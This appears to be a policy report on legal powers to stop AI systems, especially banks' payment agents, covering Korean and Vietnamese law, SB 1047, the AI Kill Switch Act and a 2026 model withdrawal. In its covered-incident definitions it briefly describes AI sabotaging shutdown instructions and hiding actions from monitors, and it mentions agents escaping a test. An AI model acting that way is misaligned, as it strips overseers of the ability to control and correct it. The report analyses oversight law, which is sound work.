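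Perez's figure of seven in forty understates how much law there is on stopping a trading agent. He chose instruments whose main purpose is to govern AI, along with the technical standards and corporate policies that accompany them, and left out laws on older activities that now use AI, such as vehicle codes. That test would exclude RTS 6, which requires trading firms to be able to cancel their orders. Thirteen of the forty are also American state laws on companion chatbots, and nine are technical standards or corporate policies, which rarely create legal duties.

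AI companies' own policies don't fill the gap. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI promise to delay or withhold development or release in some circumstances, but Perez found nothing in their safety frameworks about stopping a model already in use. Microsoft's more practical 2022 standard requires developers to describe how to roll a system back or turn its features off, and how long each takes to reach every endpoint. This delay is the propagation time in the exposure formula, and a bank could usefully ask any supplier for it.

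### Korea and Vietnam

Article 60 of Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization lets the head of any central government agency request an "emergency shutdown" from a company that develops, uses or provides the technology, if this is necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The company must comply unless it has good cause not to.

A bank that uses a payment agent could receive such a request, because Article 60 covers users as well as developers. But emptying a customer's account does not normally endanger her life, so the loss alone would not justify a shutdown.

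Article 60 lets the minister responsible for technology recommend, but not require, that companies adopt shutdown measures, so a company could have to activate a mechanism that nobody had required it to build. Perez doubts that the power to request a shutdown would work in an emergency, because it is spread across the whole central government and no dedicated institution is responsible for it. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, mentions emergency shutdown only in a provision that funds research into how to implement it.

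Vietnam's law has applied since March 2026 and divides responsibilities more clearly. If a serious incident occurs, Article 12 requires developers and providers to fix, temporarily suspend or recall the system and to notify the authorities. Companies that use the system must record and report the incident and help fix it. The state can also require a temporary suspension, a recall or a reassessment when necessary.

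Article 12 covers more than physical harm, so it could apply to a bank's payment agent if a run of wrong payments counted as a serious incident. If the bank had rented the agent from a software company, the duty to suspend it would fall first on that company. Under the EU AI Act, by contrast, the bank must suspend its own use of a dangerous high-risk system. The Vietnamese rule seems less suitable for payments, because the bank can block the agent's credentials at once and probably learns of the fault first.

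Financial systems that were already running when the law took effect have 18 months to comply, until the start of September 2027. Before then, the Vietnamese authority can request that a company suspend or end the use of such a system if it determines that the system poses a risk of serious harm, even if no incident has occurred.

### California's vetoed bill

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", covering the training of a model, the model itself and every derivative under the developer's control. Developers would also have had to state in advance when they would carry one out. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, he objected, among other things, that the bill's requirements did not depend on whether a model was used in a high-risk setting.

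A full shutdown under SB 1047 would have affected a bank's agent only by taking away its model. As with other halts at the model, the bank's own program could have continued to send payments that the model had already approved. The bill would at least have required developers to consider the risk that a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure.

California and New York have since passed laws that require developers of the most capable AI models, called frontier models, to report critical safety incidents. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an authority within 24 hours. Neither law gives that authority the power to stop the model.

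### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July 2026 Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), also known as H.R. 9917. Perez describes it as the first American proposal to give a public authority power over an AI system in operation. Companies covered by the bill would have to maintain the ability to do four things:

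- stop inference, meaning stop the model from producing output
- end users' access to the system
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk
- shut the system down

The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to take any of these steps, or another proportionate one, after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The company would carry out the order itself. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the bill would not give officials a shutdown button or direct access to a developer's servers.

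A covered incident would include an AI sabotaging an instruction to shut it down, hiding its actions from a monitoring system, or pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. It would also include unintended conduct that killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million of economic damage.

A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its telemetry (the records of its operation). It would also have to notify users as far as practicable and confirm that it had carried out the order. Officials would then verify its compliance. Defying the order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

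The duty to preserve evidence would help investigators find out why a model failed. But to identify suppliers that a payment agent had paid twice, they would also need the bank's records and the logs of the program that controls the agent. The developer normally has neither, and the bill would not require the bank to keep them.

Perez notes that the bill sets no order for the four measures, no time limit on a shutdown and no conditions for restarting. It also does not define a safe state. The Secretary would have to consider whether to require a graduated response, which could include slowing the system down, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving the services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version.

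### Would it reach a bank's payment agent?

The bill applies to systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million. It covers a company only if the company offers the technology to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A bank that rents a model to run an agent that pays the bank's own invoices would not meet those conditions, but the model's developer might. If so, the Secretary could order the developer to suspend the bank's account. This would stop the agent from making new decisions but would not cancel payments already submitted to the bank.

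The $100 million damage threshold is also far too high to cover most payment faults. An agent that sent $10,000 a second to the wrong accounts would take two hours and 47 minutes to reach it. Knight Capital, which lost about $10 million a minute, would have reached it in roughly ten minutes. Even then, the Secretary would have to learn of the loss and consult two other officials before ordering a stop, and the company would have 15 days to report the incident.

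The threshold makes more sense for a fault that affects many companies at once. Suppose an update to a model causes the agents of 1,000 companies to misread account numbers, and each company loses $100,000. The losses total $100 million, but each company sees only a modest loss and may blame its own software. The developer or a government agency could more easily notice the pattern.

The table compares the laws and bills on these points.

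| Law or bill | Who can order a stop? | Trigger | Target | Does it reach a bank's payment agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korea, Article 60 | The head of any central government agency | Imminent harm to life or body | A technology in operation, or a service | Yes, but not for a financial loss alone |
| Vietnam, Article 12 | The responsible state agency | A serious incident | The AI system | Probably, if the incident is serious enough |
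| California, SB 1047 (vetoed) | The developer | Conditions the developer sets beforehand | Training, the model and its derivatives | Only by cutting off its model |
| US, AI Kill Switch Act (not passed) | The Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident | The developer's system, or access to it | Only by cutting off its model |

The AI Kill Switch Act might not have covered the incident that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers only incidents outside structured testing, but the break-in at Hugging Face began inside an OpenAI test, with a model the company had not released. Lawyers could argue about whether agents that escape a test are still part of it. It would be simpler to exempt only conduct that stays within the test environment.

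### What has happened in Congress

The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it in the "lame duck" session, between the November election and the start of the new Congress in January. Otherwise, someone will have to reintroduce it. Its prospects may then improve, because House Democrats, who will control the chamber, have elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post.

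Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, proposed the AI Emergency Button Act in September. His bill would also require advanced models sold in the United States to have a kill switch, but would let the companies decide whether to use it. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that neither Kennedy's bill nor two other AI bills had a timetable for a vote.

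Kennedy tried to speed up his bill on 16 September by asking for unanimous consent, which a single senator can refuse. Rand Paul, another Republican, refused. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a committee to study the risks first. Kennedy rejected the committee as another delay.

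Paul's question also applies to payments. If the duty applied only to companies that sell advanced models, a bank that rented a model would not have to build its own switch. But the bank could still lose the model whenever the seller used its switch, and Kennedy's public description of the bill did not cover what should happen to the bank's unfinished payments.

Other proposals focus more on the development or release of AI than on systems already in use. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators have drafted another bill, which would let the government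 block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. Neither bill would help much if a payment agent went wrong after its model had passed every check.

The Stop Rogue AI Act, which two House members announced on 9 September, is more relevant to the bank. It would ask the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop ways to find and control AI agents. According to WLRN, the guidelines would cover how organisations should track their agents, verify who built them and monitor what they do. A company has to know which agents it is running before it can stop them, so even voluntary guidelines could be more useful for payments than a federal shutdown order.

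### The case for a public power

The best argument for letting a public authority order a shutdown is that an AI company has a financial interest in keeping its model running. The company also usually knows the most about the model, designs the tests and interprets the results. Perez found that the law often lets the regulated company decide whether the conditions for a stop are met. A company that has just launched its main product may take longer than an outsider to decide that they are.

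A public authority could also make several companies act together. Perez gives the example of Conficker, a computer worm that spread from 2008. Antivirus companies, internet providers and the organisations that manage web addresses worked together to contain it, but nobody could compel them, and any of them could have left. An agent that runs on one company's servers, uses another's model and pays through a third's gateway would present a similar problem.

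The US government has already intervened without a dedicated law. In June 2026, OpenAI delayed releasing its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, under protest. A statute would at least specify who may order a stop and how to challenge it. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the AI Kill Switch Act as a response to systems that could cause catastrophic harm. Under the bill, a company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, and the Secretary would then have five days to respond. The order would remain in force meanwhile, and the company could also go to court.

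### The cost of stopping a widely used model

A shutdown also affects people whose agents are working properly. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the bill raises concerns about business continuity.

Suppose 5,000 companies pay their suppliers through agents that use the same model, and each pays out €100,000 a day. One company makes a mistake in its agent's instructions. Shutting down the model would stop the faulty agent from paying out that company's €100,000 a day, but it would hold up €500 million a day across all 5,000 companies. Suspending the one company's account would give the same protection without affecting the others.

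If the fault is in the model, however, suspending one account would leave 4,999 faulty agents running. The developer could block every request that involves a payment and leave the model available for other work, provided it had already built a way to identify those requests. The authority would also need to find out quickly whether the fault was in the model or in one company's software, and a mistake either way could be expensive.

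Perez proposes an emergency power that takes some of this into account. An order would identify the activity to stop, limit the disruption to other users, give reasons, expire after a short period unless renewed, and set the conditions for a restart. It could also be directed at the gateways that carry an agent's requests to its tools. For a payment agent, intervening at the gateway would be more useful than intervening at the model, because a gateway could block transfers while still letting the agent read invoices and answer staff.

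### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The withdrawal of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 is an example of a government stopping a model without a law designed for the purpose. Fable 5, the public version, had filters that sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Mythos 5 was the same model with some safeguards lifted, and only a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies could use it.

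On 12 June, three days after the public release, the Commerce Department used an export-control measure to tell Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees. The department pointed to a demonstrated way of bypassing the safeguards but disclosed no specific national security finding. Perez cites an Axios report that Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down.

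Anthropic argued that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had similar abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted it to do so through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts".

An order about foreign nationals cut off everyone because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality. A stop can be only as narrow as the controls the developer has already built. The government validated the filter that Anthropic trained to block the bypass. The withdrawal lasted 19 days.

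Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the government would probably have needed different grounds. A known way around a model's safeguards is not by itself a covered incident, because it causes no damage and does not involve the model resisting its developer. If the Secretary had found a covered incident, Anthropic could have asked for reconsideration by 14 June and should have had an answer by 19 June, but the models would have stayed off in the meantime. Under the bill, silence counts as a refusal, so Anthropic might still have waited without learning the government's reasons.

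The case provides little evidence of how much disruption a shutdown would cause, because few companies can have come to depend on Fable 5 in three days. Withdrawing a model that thousands of businesses had used for a year would be much more serious. A company that paid 200 invoices a month through such a model would have about 125 to pay by other means during a 19-day withdrawal. It could probably pay them by hand if somebody still had access to the bank account and knew which invoices the agent had already paid. A bank whose agents handled thousands of payments an hour would need a tested replacement.

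### Guidance for banks

US banking regulators already oversee the banks that would run these agents, but their April 2026 guidance on model risk (the risk of losses from a faulty or misused model) excludes generative and agentic AI. It therefore sets no expectations for how a bank should stop a payment agent built on a language model.

This can produce an odd division within one payment system. If a bank uses a conventional statistical model to estimate the chance that a payment is fraudulent, and an AI agent to decide whether to send it, the guidance would cover the model but not the agent. Waiting to write detailed guidance makes some sense when the technology changes every few months. But a few basic expectations, such as being able to revoke an agent's credentials and find out the status of its payments, would not depend on which model the agent used.

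The exclusion leaves banks' other duties in place. Regulators can still act against unsafe banking practices, and a broker that gives an agent access to an exchange must still follow the market access rule that Knight Capital broke.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together financial authorities from the largest economies, consulted on sound practices for AI in June 2026. The FSB cannot impose legal duties on banks, so national regulators would have to put any stop requirement into their own rules or guidance.

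An international body is well placed to consider shutdowns that cross borders. If the US government ordered a developer to withdraw a model, a bank in Frankfurt could lose its payment agents in the middle of the working day. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the developer would have to notify the bank only as far as practicable, and the bank could not appeal under the bill because only the company that received the order can. German and American supervisors could agree beforehand to warn each other of such orders, but the bank would still need a way to complete urgent payments without the model.
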